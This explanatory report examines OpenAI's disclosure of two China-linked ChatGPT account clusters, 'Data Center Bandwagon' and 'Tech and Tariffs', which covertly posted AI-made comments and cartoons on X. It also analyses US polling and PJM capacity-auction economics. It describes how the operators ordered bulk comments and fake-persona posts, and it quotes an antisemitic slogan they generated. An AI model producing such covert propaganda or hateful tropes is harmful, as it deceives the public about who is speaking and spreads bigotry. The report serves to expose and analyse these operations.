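# How two China-linked groups of ChatGPT accounts targeted US debates on data centers and tariffs

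## The two banned clusters and the debates they entered

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users had asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons about American policy, and accounts on X then posted the results while hiding who was behind them. OpenAI's accompanying threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers both groups (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). The first campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", blamed the data centers that run AI systems for rising household electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked US trade and technology policy.

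OpenAI calls each group a cluster, meaning a set of ChatGPT accounts that it judged to be working together. Only the Data Center Bandwagon cluster was about data centers. Tech and Tariffs touched on AI as one of several fields of US-China competition, along with rare earths, 5G and new energy. OpenAI offers no evidence that the same people ran both clusters, though it slips once into the singular ("the operation") in its introduction.

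| | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI data centers as a cause of higher electricity bills | US tariffs and technology policy as a bid for dominance |
| Other subjects | Insults aimed at Chinese dissidents and commentators | Attacks on the US and Israel, antisemitic tropes, harassment of Chinese dissidents |
| Intended audience | Mainly Americans; also overseas Chinese | International, including Taiwan |
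| Language of the prompts | Simplified Chinese | Simplified Chinese |
| Language of the output | English and Chinese | Mostly English for the posts on X; also Chinese, Italian and Japanese |
| What the operators asked for | Short comments, comic strips, edited images, internal work reports, code for handling social media accounts | Short comments, cartoons of President Trump, articles, internal work reports, a concept for monitoring online opinion |
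| Likely operator, in OpenAI's judgment | A social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | Not identified; the prompts used terms typical of China's public security system |

Most of this comes from the prompts and documents the operators gave ChatGPT, which OpenAI could read. The bottom row gives OpenAI's attribution, its judgment about who ran each operation, which it qualifies with "likely" in both cases.

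### What OpenAI could see

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public debate, and it is covert when the people behind it hide who they are. A covert operation can still make true claims about its subject. The Data Center Bandwagon operators posed as Americans, but their posts appeared alongside links to genuine news stories about the power market, and data centers do use a great deal of electricity. Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that this was "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. He described the operators as trying to interfere in a debate that already existed.

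The operators made their content with ChatGPT accounts, and they, or people working with them, published it through social media accounts, mostly on X. OpenAI can read what ChatGPT users type and what the chatbot produces, and it can ban users, but it has no such access to X. To show that a comment or cartoon had reached the public, its investigators had to find the same text or image on X and match it to ChatGPT output. OpenAI reproduces screenshots of such matches but does not explain how it searched for them or how much of the output it never found.

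This is also why OpenAI calls the X accounts "likely inauthentic". An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why, and OpenAI had to judge that from outside, by how the accounts behaved. Banning a ChatGPT account does not remove the X account that posted its output; only X can do that. This separation between platforms matters most for another set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised, because none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to Tech and Tariffs through their interactions on X, which is weaker evidence than a match between a prompt and a post.

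The location of the ChatGPT users is partly inferred. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the operators connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. But they wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and revealed a lot about themselves in internal work reports, which they uploaded to ChatGPT or had it write and edit. These reports need to be read carefully because they mix past work with ambitions. One discussed building a presence on Facebook at length, yet every data-center post that OpenAI shows comes from X.

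### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI's fourteen-page report leaves out several basic facts. OpenAI does not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned or when. It paraphrases the prompts and quotes a few words from them, but prints none in full. It does not name the operators, the technology company that probably employed some of them, or the provincial governments that were the company's likely clients. It also does not say how many posts it traced, or which grid operator and regional newspaper the operators drew on for their comic strips.

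The report does not support any figure for how many accounts OpenAI banned, although some reposts of the news say "hundreds". X published a count of about 200 in August, but it was counting accounts on its own platform.

So outsiders cannot work out the size of either campaign from the report. OpenAI told journalists that the data-center operation was "small scale" and short, according to *OpenAI says a suspected China-linked influence operation tried to sway the debate* (2026), a Business Insider article reposted by Business News Orange County. That seems plausible, since OpenAI found little on X, but it is the company's own description. OpenAI is also an interested party, because its business needs data centers, and it is the only source for the prompts.

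### When it happened

OpenAI's report gives no start or end date for either cluster, so the chronology relies on what its staff told the press. Nimmo dated the data-center activity to roughly late 2025 through early 2026, in the account that Business News Orange County reposted. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* also dates it to "this past winter".

The tariff posts seem to have come a little earlier. The Business Insider article dates them to around October 2025, when President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. OpenAI mentions the same announcement, but in a passage about the posts attacking OpenAI, so October is an approximate date for the cartoons and comments.

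The announcement followed on OpenAI's website on 10 June 2026. OpenAI also put each half of the report online as a separate case study, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) and *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), both dated 1 June. Both pages state that the material first appeared in the June report, so 1 June can hardly be the day they were published. OpenAI most likely dates its case studies to the first of the month, as *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a case study from the previous autumn's report, is dated 1 October.

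On 27 August 2026, X separately said it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, about 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*.

### The dispute over data centers

Data centers, which house the computers that AI systems run on, take up a lot of land, use large amounts of power and often need water for cooling. Americans had been arguing about them for months by the time OpenAI published its report. In 2025, Oregon became one of the first states to make utilities charge data centers different electricity prices from other industries. On 2 June 2026, eight days before the announcement, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centers by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The next month, New York's governor,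 Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Texas, under a Republican governor, also paused permits for large data centers. President Trump has defended the projects for the jobs and tax revenue they bring. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that they do create local jobs, though fewer than the industry's advocates claim.

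Both sides tend to oversimplify how data centers affect electricity bills. Data centers add to demand, which can raise prices for everyone on the same grid. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) lists other causes cited by the industry and outside energy observers: an outdated grid, a shortage of generating capacity at peak times, red tape, and the cost of protecting equipment against storms and wildfires. A post blaming data centers for a higher bill is therefore partly true but incomplete.

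By June people were also arguing about who was behind the opposition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had claimed that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", and several technology investors suspected a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found little evidence for this. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a group at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns online, said "We haven't found much." OpenAI's findings do not supply that evidence, because they concern social media accounts posing as Americans and contain nothing about payments to real American activists.

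### What the polls measured

Published figures for the share of Americans who oppose a data center in their area range from 32% to 75%. Some of the spread is due to quick changes in opinion, but a lot of it is due to how the question was asked.

Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for the polling firm Gallup that 71% were opposed in March 2026. Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology, and offered two answers in favor and two against. In almost the same weeks, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question but let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and found 49% opposed. The 22-point gap came from this middle option, not from a change in opinion. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg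 Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that when the question was repeated that summer, a quarter of respondents still chose the middle answer.

The lowest opposition figure, 32%, comes from a Harvard/MIT poll, which is also the oldest. YouGov conducted it in November 2025, months before the two research groups published it. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that respondents considered a data center "in your area" together with a petrochemical facility, a car factory and an e-commerce warehouse. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a poll from the following summer that covered ten kinds of local development and also found relatively low opposition, at 46%. In both polls, more than a quarter of respondents took neither side.

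Mentioning AI in the question seems to matter less. Change Research (2026) asked the question with and without mentioning AI, and national support for building data centers was only slightly lower when the question mentioned AI.

Several other polls fall between these extremes or above them. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) used wording close to Gallup's. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports the highest figure, from a survey by Embold Research for Heatmap Pro. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* has the most recent numbers, from a survey taken after the midterm elections.

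| Poll | When | Respondents | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/MIT (Salata Institute) | November 2025 | Adults | 32% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Adult citizens | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | Adults | 71% | 27% |
| University of Virginia | Published June 2026 | Adults | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | Adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
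| Public First (ITIF) | Published August 2026 | Americans | 46% | 26% |
| Embold Research (TechRadar) | Mid-August 2026 | Registered voters | 75% | Not given |
| Rasmussen Reports | 15–17 November 2026 | Likely voters | 57% | 35% |

Repeated questions show the trend more reliably than a comparison down the columns, because each pollster asked something slightly different. The repeated questions all show increases. Annenberg's figure rose by 12 points between spring and summer, and Rasmussen's rose from 52% in July to 57% in November. Most of this growth came after the winter in which the Data Center Bandwagon accounts were active.

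On electricity bills in particular, the operators had picked a belief that was already common. In the Harvard/MIT poll, taken around the time their activity began, 66% of respondents expected a local data center to raise electricity prices. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that when the Pew Research Center asked a differently worded question in the summer of 2026, 50% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January.

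Other grievances, however, probably moved people more than electricity prices did. When the Harvard/MIT researchers compared people's expectations, the effect on quality of life in the community counted for nearly three times as much as electricity prices or any other factor they measured. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, naming water and energy equally often. About one in five gave economic reasons, including higher utility bills.

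## Turning electricity news into posts and comic strips

The Data Center Bandwagon operators worked from real reporting. In one case OpenAI describes, they took a regional newspaper's story about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power suppliers to be available in a future year. Writing in Simplified Chinese, they asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the auction prices and for short comments in English. They told it to argue in the comments that peak electricity demand was pushing capacity prices up, that the new demand came from data centers and AI applications, and that ordinary households would end up paying.

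A set of likely inauthentic accounts then posted the comments and images on X, with links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction, #datacentersuccess and #datacenters. The hashtags were an odd choice for reaching people worried about their bills, since "capacity auction" is power-industry jargon and #datacentersuccess reads like something a developer would post. When the Clemson researcher Darren Linvill searched data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, every post he found dated from January 2026, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

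The operators also had ChatGPT put X or YouTube links in front of text, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. OpenAI does not connect these clerical tasks specifically to the data-center posts.

### Which story they used

OpenAI did not name the grid operator or the newspaper, but later coverage makes both fairly easy to guess. The Next Web reported that several of the #capacityauction posts linked to local coverage of the 2027/2028 auction held by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In August, X published its own examples of suspected Chinese posts, one of which promoted an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news website, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. Linvill said some of X's examples had already appeared in OpenAI's report.

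The website had covered the PJM auction on 29 December 2025, twelve days after the result came out and just before the January posts. In that story, Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) blamed the supply shortage mainly on "data centers and artificial intelligence applications". OpenAI's summary of the prompts has nearly the same phrase, but PJM's own announcement does not. The similar wording suggests that this was probably the story the operators gave ChatGPT. David Higgins II, the site's owner and publisher, told the Washington Free Beacon that he had no relationship with the accounts and had not authorized them to promote anything.

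A stronger claim is that the operators forged a Maryland outlet's work. Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers* reproduces a passage from a New York Times story of 9 July 2026 describing a ChatGPT comic strip "made to look as if" a Maryland news outlet had published it. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a report from a threat-intelligence company, has almost the same wording. The two sources do not independently confirm the claim, because the Times story featured Alethea's research and came out on the same day. Neither explains what made the strip look like the outlet's own.

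The Times credits OpenAI with finding that people in China made the strip, but OpenAI says in its report only that the operators wanted strips "based on reporting from a legitimate regional paper". Perhaps the image carried the outlet's name, or OpenAI's staff told reporters more than they wrote down. A homemade comic posted beside a link to the outlet's article could also have looked like the outlet's work without any forgery. In the remarks the Free Beacon quoted, Higgins objected to the promotion of his site's content and did not mention a fake comic. There is good evidence that the operators borrowed the outlet's reporting, but little that they forged a publication.

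### What the images showed

The strip that drew the most attention shows a businessman chomping on a cigar and holding bags marked with dollar signs while a family reacts in shock to its electricity bill, according to Al Jazeera's *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres*. The Times appears to describe the same strip, mentioning a tycoon with a cigar and bags of cash.

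Another comic, in the screenshots X released in August, was titled "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!" A line at the bottom read "ELECTRICITY RATEPAYERS GET STUCK WITH THE COST!", according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X described such cartoons as AI-generated but didn't name the tool, so it is unclear whether this one came from ChatGPT.

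The operators also had a quicker method. They gave ChatGPT existing, generic images of the electricity market and had it add text about ordinary people subsidizing AI infrastructure. For one example, OpenAI prints both the original picture of a data center and the edited version that a likely inauthentic account posted on X.

### How a capacity auction works

A grid needs enough power plants to get through the hours when supply is tightest, even if some of those plants sit idle for most of the year. Those plants may not earn enough from selling electricity to stay open. PJM therefore runs a separate market in which it pays suppliers for a promise to be available. The industry calls this promise capacity.

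PJM first forecasts peak demand for a "delivery year", which runs from June to May. It adds a reserve large enough that shortages should force it to cut off customers on no more than about one day in ten years. Suppliers, including power plants and customers who agree to use less when the grid is strained, then offer capacity at a price. PJM adjusts the amount of capacity in each offer for how reliably that kind of supplier performs when the system is at greatest risk, so a plant able to produce 100 megawatts counts for less than 100. It accepts the cheapest offers first, within the limits of its transmission lines, and pays all accepted suppliers the same clearing price, in dollars per megawatt per day, unless a local bottleneck requires a higher one. Utilities and other electricity retailers pay the cost and recover it from their customers.

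The posts drew on news of PJM's capacity auction for June 2027 to May 2028. PJM (2025) announced on 17 December 2025 that it had bought 134,479 megawatts of capacity at $333.44 per megawatt-day. Even with the capacity that some utilities arrange for themselves, PJM was 6,623 megawatts short of its target, the first time its whole region had fallen short.

The price was $333.44 because that was the most PJM could pay. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, had complained to federal regulators about rising prices, and the settlement of his complaint set a temporary cap. PJM calculated that the price would have been $529.80 without the cap, according to *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), a notice from the electricity retailer Calpine Energy Solutions.

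PJM normally holds its main auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held this one only about 18 months before, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). A high price is supposed to attract new power plants, but 18 months is not much time to build one.

### What the price means for a household

Suppose a household is responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, or 0.003 megawatts. At the price in the posts, its capacity would cost 0.003 × $333.44 × 365, which comes to about $365 a year, or $30 a month. The same sum for other years, with the regional clearing prices that PJM has published, looks like this:

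| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Cost of 3 kilowatts for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/2019 | $164.77 | $180 |
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $356 |

The largest increase came in the auction for 2025/2026, when the price rose more than ninefold. In the auction the operators wrote about, the price was only 1.3% higher than in the previous one. The 2024/2025 price was the lowest in at least eight years, so measuring from it makes the increase look as large as possible. Compared with 2018/2019, the price has roughly doubled.

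The $365 is an illustration, not an actual charge. It covers the household's whole capacity cost, including what it would owe if there were no data centers. It also assumes that PJM buys one kilowatt of capacity for each kilowatt of peak demand. PJM's conversion factor for this auction was 0.926 because of how it discounts suppliers' capacity, which would lower the figure to about $338. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they do not pay the auction price for all the capacity they need. State regulators and each utility's rates then determine how much of the cost reaches households and when. The figure also excludes the rest of the bill, such as charges for the electricity itself and the wires that deliver it.

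The most important omission for judging the posts is timing. The $333.44 price does not take effect until June 2027. In January 2026, a family whose utility bought capacity at auction was paying for it at the 2025/2026 price of $269.92.

Forecast bill increases are smaller than the auction prices might suggest. St. John (2025), in *PJM’s Capacity Costs Hit Record As Grid Falls Short On Supply*, reported that some PJM customers could expect increases of 1.5% to 5% in the twelve months from June 2026. The increase in the example is similar: moving from the 2025/2026 price to the 2026/2027 price adds about $65 a year, or 3% of a $2,000 annual bill.

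### Do data centers raise peak demand?

Data centers account for nearly all of the growth in PJM's forecasts of peak demand. The peak that PJM expected for 2027/2028 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than the one it had used in the previous auction, and PJM attributed nearly 5,100 of those megawatts to data centers. Figures from PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, agree. In its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), the data-center demand included in the forecast rises from 11,993 megawatts for the 2026/2027 auction to 17,071 for the next one.

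Much of the demand in these forecasts does not exist yet, though. The monitor found that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the December auction's $16.4 billion cost, and that about $6.2 billion of that $6.5 billion was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If developers delay or cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity they did not need. PJM expected to lower its forecast for 2027/2028. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a study on the New Jersey state government's website, points out that uncertainty about data-center growth also discourages investment in new supply, which keeps prices high.

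### Does that demand raise capacity prices?

Here the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, mostly supports the posts. In an analysis quoted by RTO Insider, it called data-center growth "the primary reason" for the tight market and high prices. The monitor calculates what an auction would have cost without data centers and compares that with the actual cost. It attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025/2026 auction to data centers. Over four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46.2% of the total cost.

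At the monitor's 40% share for the December auction, data centers would account for about $145 of the $365 for the household above. This estimate is rough because the calculation removes data centers but holds the rest of the market fixed. Without data centers, lower prices might have led some power plants to close, which would have raised prices again somewhat.

The monitor also states that data centers do not explain the whole increase in capacity costs, and much of the disagreement is about supply. In the December auction, new and upgraded plants added only 774 megawatts, while demand was forecast to grow by 5,250. In its later report on the shortfall, PJM blamed both a surge in data-center demand and "global supply chain friction". The New Jersey study likewise found that obstacles outside the market were keeping developers from building fast enough. Gene Yaw, a Republican state senator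 in Pennsylvania, instead blamed policies favoring renewable energy for closing older plants too early. One can accept the monitor's estimate and still think slow construction is the problem, because the price depends on the gap between demand and supply.

The price cap complicates the argument further, because once an auction reaches the cap, extra demand from data centers reduces the grid's reserves without raising the price. PJM (2026) announced the results for 2028/2029 in July 2026. Forecast demand had risen by about another 2,000 megawatts and the shortfall had grown to 6,831 megawatts, but the price fell 2.5%, to $325, because the cap had come down slightly.

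### Do households pay?

Capacity is only part of the wholesale cost of electricity, and wholesale costs are only part of a household's bill, as PJM noted when it announced both auctions. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM's region cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centers on the capacity market. The difference of $11.11, or 9.7% of the actual cost, is a little over one cent per kilowatt-hour. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $111 extra if its utility passed on the whole amount evenly.

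That estimate is probably incomplete because it covers only capacity. Data centers can also raise the price of the electricity itself and the cost of transmission lines, as Utility Dive pointed out when it reported a similar figure. The total effect on households could therefore be larger, but the monitor's figures do not show by how much.

The complaint about fairness in the operators' X posts was close to the official one. The monitor wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction and have them buy capacity in a separate one, so that they stop imposing costs on other customers. In a statement on the same December auction, *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices*, Maryland's public advocate for utility customers complained of "the extraordinary costs being imposed on Maryland residential customers" to meet data centers' demand.

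### The 75.5% and 267% figures

Some news outlets covering OpenAI's report added much larger numbers to show that the concern about prices was real. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* reported that PJM's monitor had blamed data centers for an "irreversible" 75.5% increase in power costs, and that wholesale prices near some data center clusters had risen by as much as 267% in five years. Both figures have a real basis, but neither measures household bills.

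The 75.5% is the increase in the total wholesale cost of power in PJM's region from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The cost rose from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Of the $58.75 increase, about $43 came from the price of electricity itself and about $14 from capacity. Capacity is the part for which the monitor has estimated data centers' contribution in dollars.

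Winter weather explains much of the rest. Winter Storm Fern hit during that quarter, and January prices were unusually high. According to Monitoring Analytics, the electricity component cost $155.39 per megawatt-hour in January and $40.38 in March. Data centers may well have made the January prices worse, but they did not use four times as much power in January as in March. The increase in the total wholesale cost was smaller over the first half of the year, at 50.3%.

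The word "irreversible" seems to paraphrase the monitor's statement that the "price impacts on customers have been very large and are not reversible", quoted in E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. That description fits capacity charges, which a completed auction locks in for a year, but not the 75.5% increase, most of which came from electricity prices that dropped again within weeks. Headlines added to the confusion, such as Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), which refers to a "power bill" although the article gives wholesale costs.

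TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, wrote that electricity prices had risen by up to 267% in areas near data centers, but it didn't mention that these were wholesale prices. A wholesale price is what utilities and other large buyers pay at a particular point on the grid. A household's rate usually combines an average of many such prices with the cost of wires, maintenance and other expenses, so the figure isn't evidence that any household's bill rose by that much. "Up to" also means that the figure describes only the most extreme locations.

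The operators cannot have relied on the 75.5% figure, because it covers a period that ended in March 2026 and the posts Linvill found date from January. Journalists introduced the figure later, when they checked whether the posts had any basis.

### Accurate claims from a hidden source

The posts misrepresented who was speaking. Someone who reads a neighbor's complaint about an electricity bill learns that data centers may be raising prices and that people nearby are angry about it. If the neighbor is really a contractor in China, the claim about prices may still be true, but the evidence of public anger is fake. The reader also can't question why the writer wants fewer data centers in America, because they don't know who the writer is.

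True claims are useful for this. A link to a real news story gives a new account some credibility, and fact-checkers have little to correct because PJM and its monitor largely agree with the post. When X announced its own findings in August, it did not call any of the claims false, and said that it suspends accounts for breaking its authenticity policy. DiResta, who spent years analyzing foreign influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that their operators usually look for real grievances and exploit them.

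The posts were still poor explanations of the power market. The Southern Maryland Chronicle's story mentioned permitting delays, supply chains and Yaw's objections, and said the effect on bills would depend on each utility's rates. OpenAI's summary of the instructions to ChatGPT includes none of this and links data centers directly to higher bills. The comic strips simplified further by showing a family already shocked by its bill, although the price in the news story would not apply for another year and a half.

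The word "subsidized" is debatable too. Data centers pay for the capacity they use, like other customers. The monitor complains that their demand raises the price for everyone else, but households don't pay that extra money to the data centers. The cartoons were also wrong about who receives the money. X described them as showing data-center operators getting rich at the public's expense, but a capacity auction pays power suppliers, such as power plant owners, and data centers are among the customers who cover the cost.

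## Cartoons of Trump and comments ordered in bulk

The Tech and Tariffs operators cared more about quantity. They often told ChatGPT how many comments to write, set a character limit for each, and asked for a colloquial tone. Likely inauthentic accounts then posted short English comments on X, along with political cartoons that ChatGPT had drawn. OpenAI doesn't say how many comments the operators requested or what the character limits were.

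The Data Center Bandwagon operators had started from a regional newspaper's story about one capacity auction, and their comments made the most sense alongside that news. OpenAI describes no comparable source for the tariff comments. A line accusing Washington of betraying its allies fits under almost any post about trade, so someone could order a batch without reading anything, but such a comment has no real article behind it to make it credible. The two clusters may have differed less than this suggests, because OpenAI describes only a few examples and both clusters asked for short comments.

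OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier group from China that also ordered comments in bulk. The group had ChatGPT write dozens of comments in Chinese criticizing a Taiwanese game, then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. It also generated hundreds of comments about a Pakistani activist. Typically, one account posted first and others replied, to make it look like a lively discussion. OpenAI does not report this reply pattern for Tech and Tariffs.

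Large numbers of posts do not guarantee readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a separate user linked to Chinese law enforcement who recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. It also covers a Russian operation in which some posts from a single batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, which ordering more comments would not change.

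### What the cartoons showed

Two of the cartoons received most of the press coverage. One shows President Trump in American flag trousers that read "America First", swinging a mallet labeled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labeled "Global Future", according to Axios. The other shows him sawing apart the ladder he is standing on, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026).

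The mallet cartoon portrays the United States as wrecking something that belongs to everyone, while the ladder cartoon shows Trump hurting himself and, presumably, his country. An American opponent of tariffs could easily have drawn the ladder cartoon. The mallet cartoon seems less suited to an American debate, and it depends heavily on its labels, since without them it shows a man hitting a wall. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: ‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate* comments that some images used by Chinese actors are clunky or too direct, and suggest little familiarity with English or with what spreads online.

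### Why leave out Xi?

The operators specified that the cartoons should depict only Trump, with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. The prompts are good evidence of the instruction, but its purpose can only be inferred, because OpenAI doesn't report that the operators gave a reason and doesn't suggest one itself.

One possible reason is fear of offending the authorities. Hong Kong Free Press (2017), reporting on censorship of images comparing Xi to Winnie the Pooh, described the Communist Party as "highly sensitive to comical depictions of its leader". Someone working in China might avoid any cartoon of Xi, even a flattering one. But that explains only half of the instruction, since a Chinese flag or a map of China would carry much less risk.

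Disguise would explain both halves, because a cartoon with nothing Chinese in it looks more like the work of an ordinary critic of Trump. The operators may also have wanted to keep attention on one side of the dispute. Xi has used tariffs too, as CyberScoop points out, and including him would invite the comparison. The operators could have had all of these reasons at once.

OpenAI's passage on the operators' identity relies on evidence such as police vocabulary in the prompts, and OpenAI mentions Xi only when it describes the content. FOX 5 NY's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (2026) wrongly presents the instruction to leave Xi out as one of OpenAI's clues to who was behind the cluster. An American cartoonist attacking Trump's tariffs might well leave Xi out too, though probably without needing to forbid it.

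### What the comments accused Washington of

The campaign's most distinctive theme was technological competition between the United States and China. The operators wrote about tariffs, AI, 5G mobile networks and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. They also covered "new energy", which in Chinese usage includes renewable power and electric vehicles, and industrial resilience, the ability to keep producing when supplies are disrupted. They claimed that the United States sought technological dominance and "rule-making power", the ability to set the terms on which other countries trade and develop technology. By this account, tariffs serve more to hold back competitors than to protect American factories.

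Other content dealt with America's treatment of its allies. It accused the country of isolationism, of hegemonism (a standard term in Chinese politics for dominating other states), and of stabbing allies in the back by valuing profit over loyalty. The first two charges are awkward to combine, since isolationism means withdrawing from the world and hegemonism means trying to run it. An essay would have to reconcile them, but a batch of one-line comments doesn't have to, because most readers will see only one or two.

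These claims are also harder to check than the ones about electricity, because no published figure can show whether Washington imposes tariffs to dominate. One post from the cluster made a more factual allegation, that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks.

OpenAI's description of the tariff prompts does not mention the argument most likely to work on Americans, that tariffs raise prices. In a Harris poll released in March 2026 and cited by Axios, seven in ten Americans said Trump's tariffs had caused them to pay higher prices. OpenAI's conclusion says that both clusters tried to connect US policy to "everyday economic anxieties", but it gives no example from the tariff cluster. The operators may have used the argument in comments that OpenAI did not describe, or they may have been thinking more about foreign readers.

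The Tech and Tariffs content on tariffs, as OpenAI describes it, was all against them, which fits with one user's instruction to ChatGPT to write content that would benefit the PRC. By contrast, OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a separate group from China that wrote comments both for and against tariffs, apparently to deepen existing divisions among Americans.

### Italian, Japanese and Chinese

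Besides English, the operators asked for content in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese. They wrote their own prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, which would have looked out of place to readers in Taiwan, where traditional characters are used. Italy and Japan are American allies, which fits the argument about betrayal, but OpenAI does not explain why the operators chose them or say where the Italian and Japanese content appeared, if it appeared.

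Another Chinese operation had already tried to exploit the issue of US tariffs in Japan. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The plan included stirring up anger about the tariffs to distract people from relations with China. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it, and OpenAI found memes complaining about the tariffs' effect on Japanese farming. OpenAI does not claim that the same people ran Tech and Tariffs.

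Writing for several countries used to require staff who knew the languages. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of Chinese companies that monitor and manipulate online opinion, reports that such staff are scarce and that generative AI may ease the shortage. An operator who writes only Chinese can now use AI to generate comments in Italian, but probably can't judge whether they sound natural.

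The Chinese-language output covered many subjects besides tariffs. The operators generated articles and large batches of short comments that praised or defended the PRC, attacked the United States and Israel, and harassed Chinese dissidents, whom OpenAI does not name. Some of it was antisemitic. OpenAI quotes the line "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion", a version of the old conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control money and the press.

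OpenAI lists this among the things the operators generated, so ChatGPT apparently wrote at least some of it. The company reports no refusals here, although in the data-center cluster its models refused to write personal attacks on one dissident. According to Reuters, the Chinese comments were meant for the comment sections of Chinese-language articles, but OpenAI's wording could equally mean that the operators generated comments and articles separately.

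The name "Tech and Tariffs" is a little misleading, given all this other material. OpenAI called technological competition the cluster's "most distinctive" theme, which doesn't mean it was the most common.

### The "water army"

One user called the social media accounts it ran a "water army" (水军, *shuijun*). *Understanding the Internet Water Army* (Wang and Rice, 2024) defines the term as organized networks of paid workers, mostly on low incomes, who produce huge numbers of posts for promotion or propaganda. The "water" refers to flooding a website with posts. An individual poster is called a "sailor", and the team leader is the "navy head".

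Posting fake comments in bulk is often commercial work. Sixth Tone's *Guns for Hire* tells the story of Laoxie, a middle school dropout in debt who joined a water army, a group of paid online commenters, in 2010. He wrote hundreds of customer reviews a day for products he had never tried. ChatGPT can produce that many comments from a few prompts, but whoever uses it still needs accounts to post them from and people to read them.

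Wang and Rice distinguish between messages that rely on quantity, where many similar posts make a topic look more or less popular, and messages that try to persuade with reasoning. Short, chatty comments ordered in a set number are the first kind. Wang and Rice also note that water armies depend little on individual identities because they usually aim to make an opinion look widely shared.

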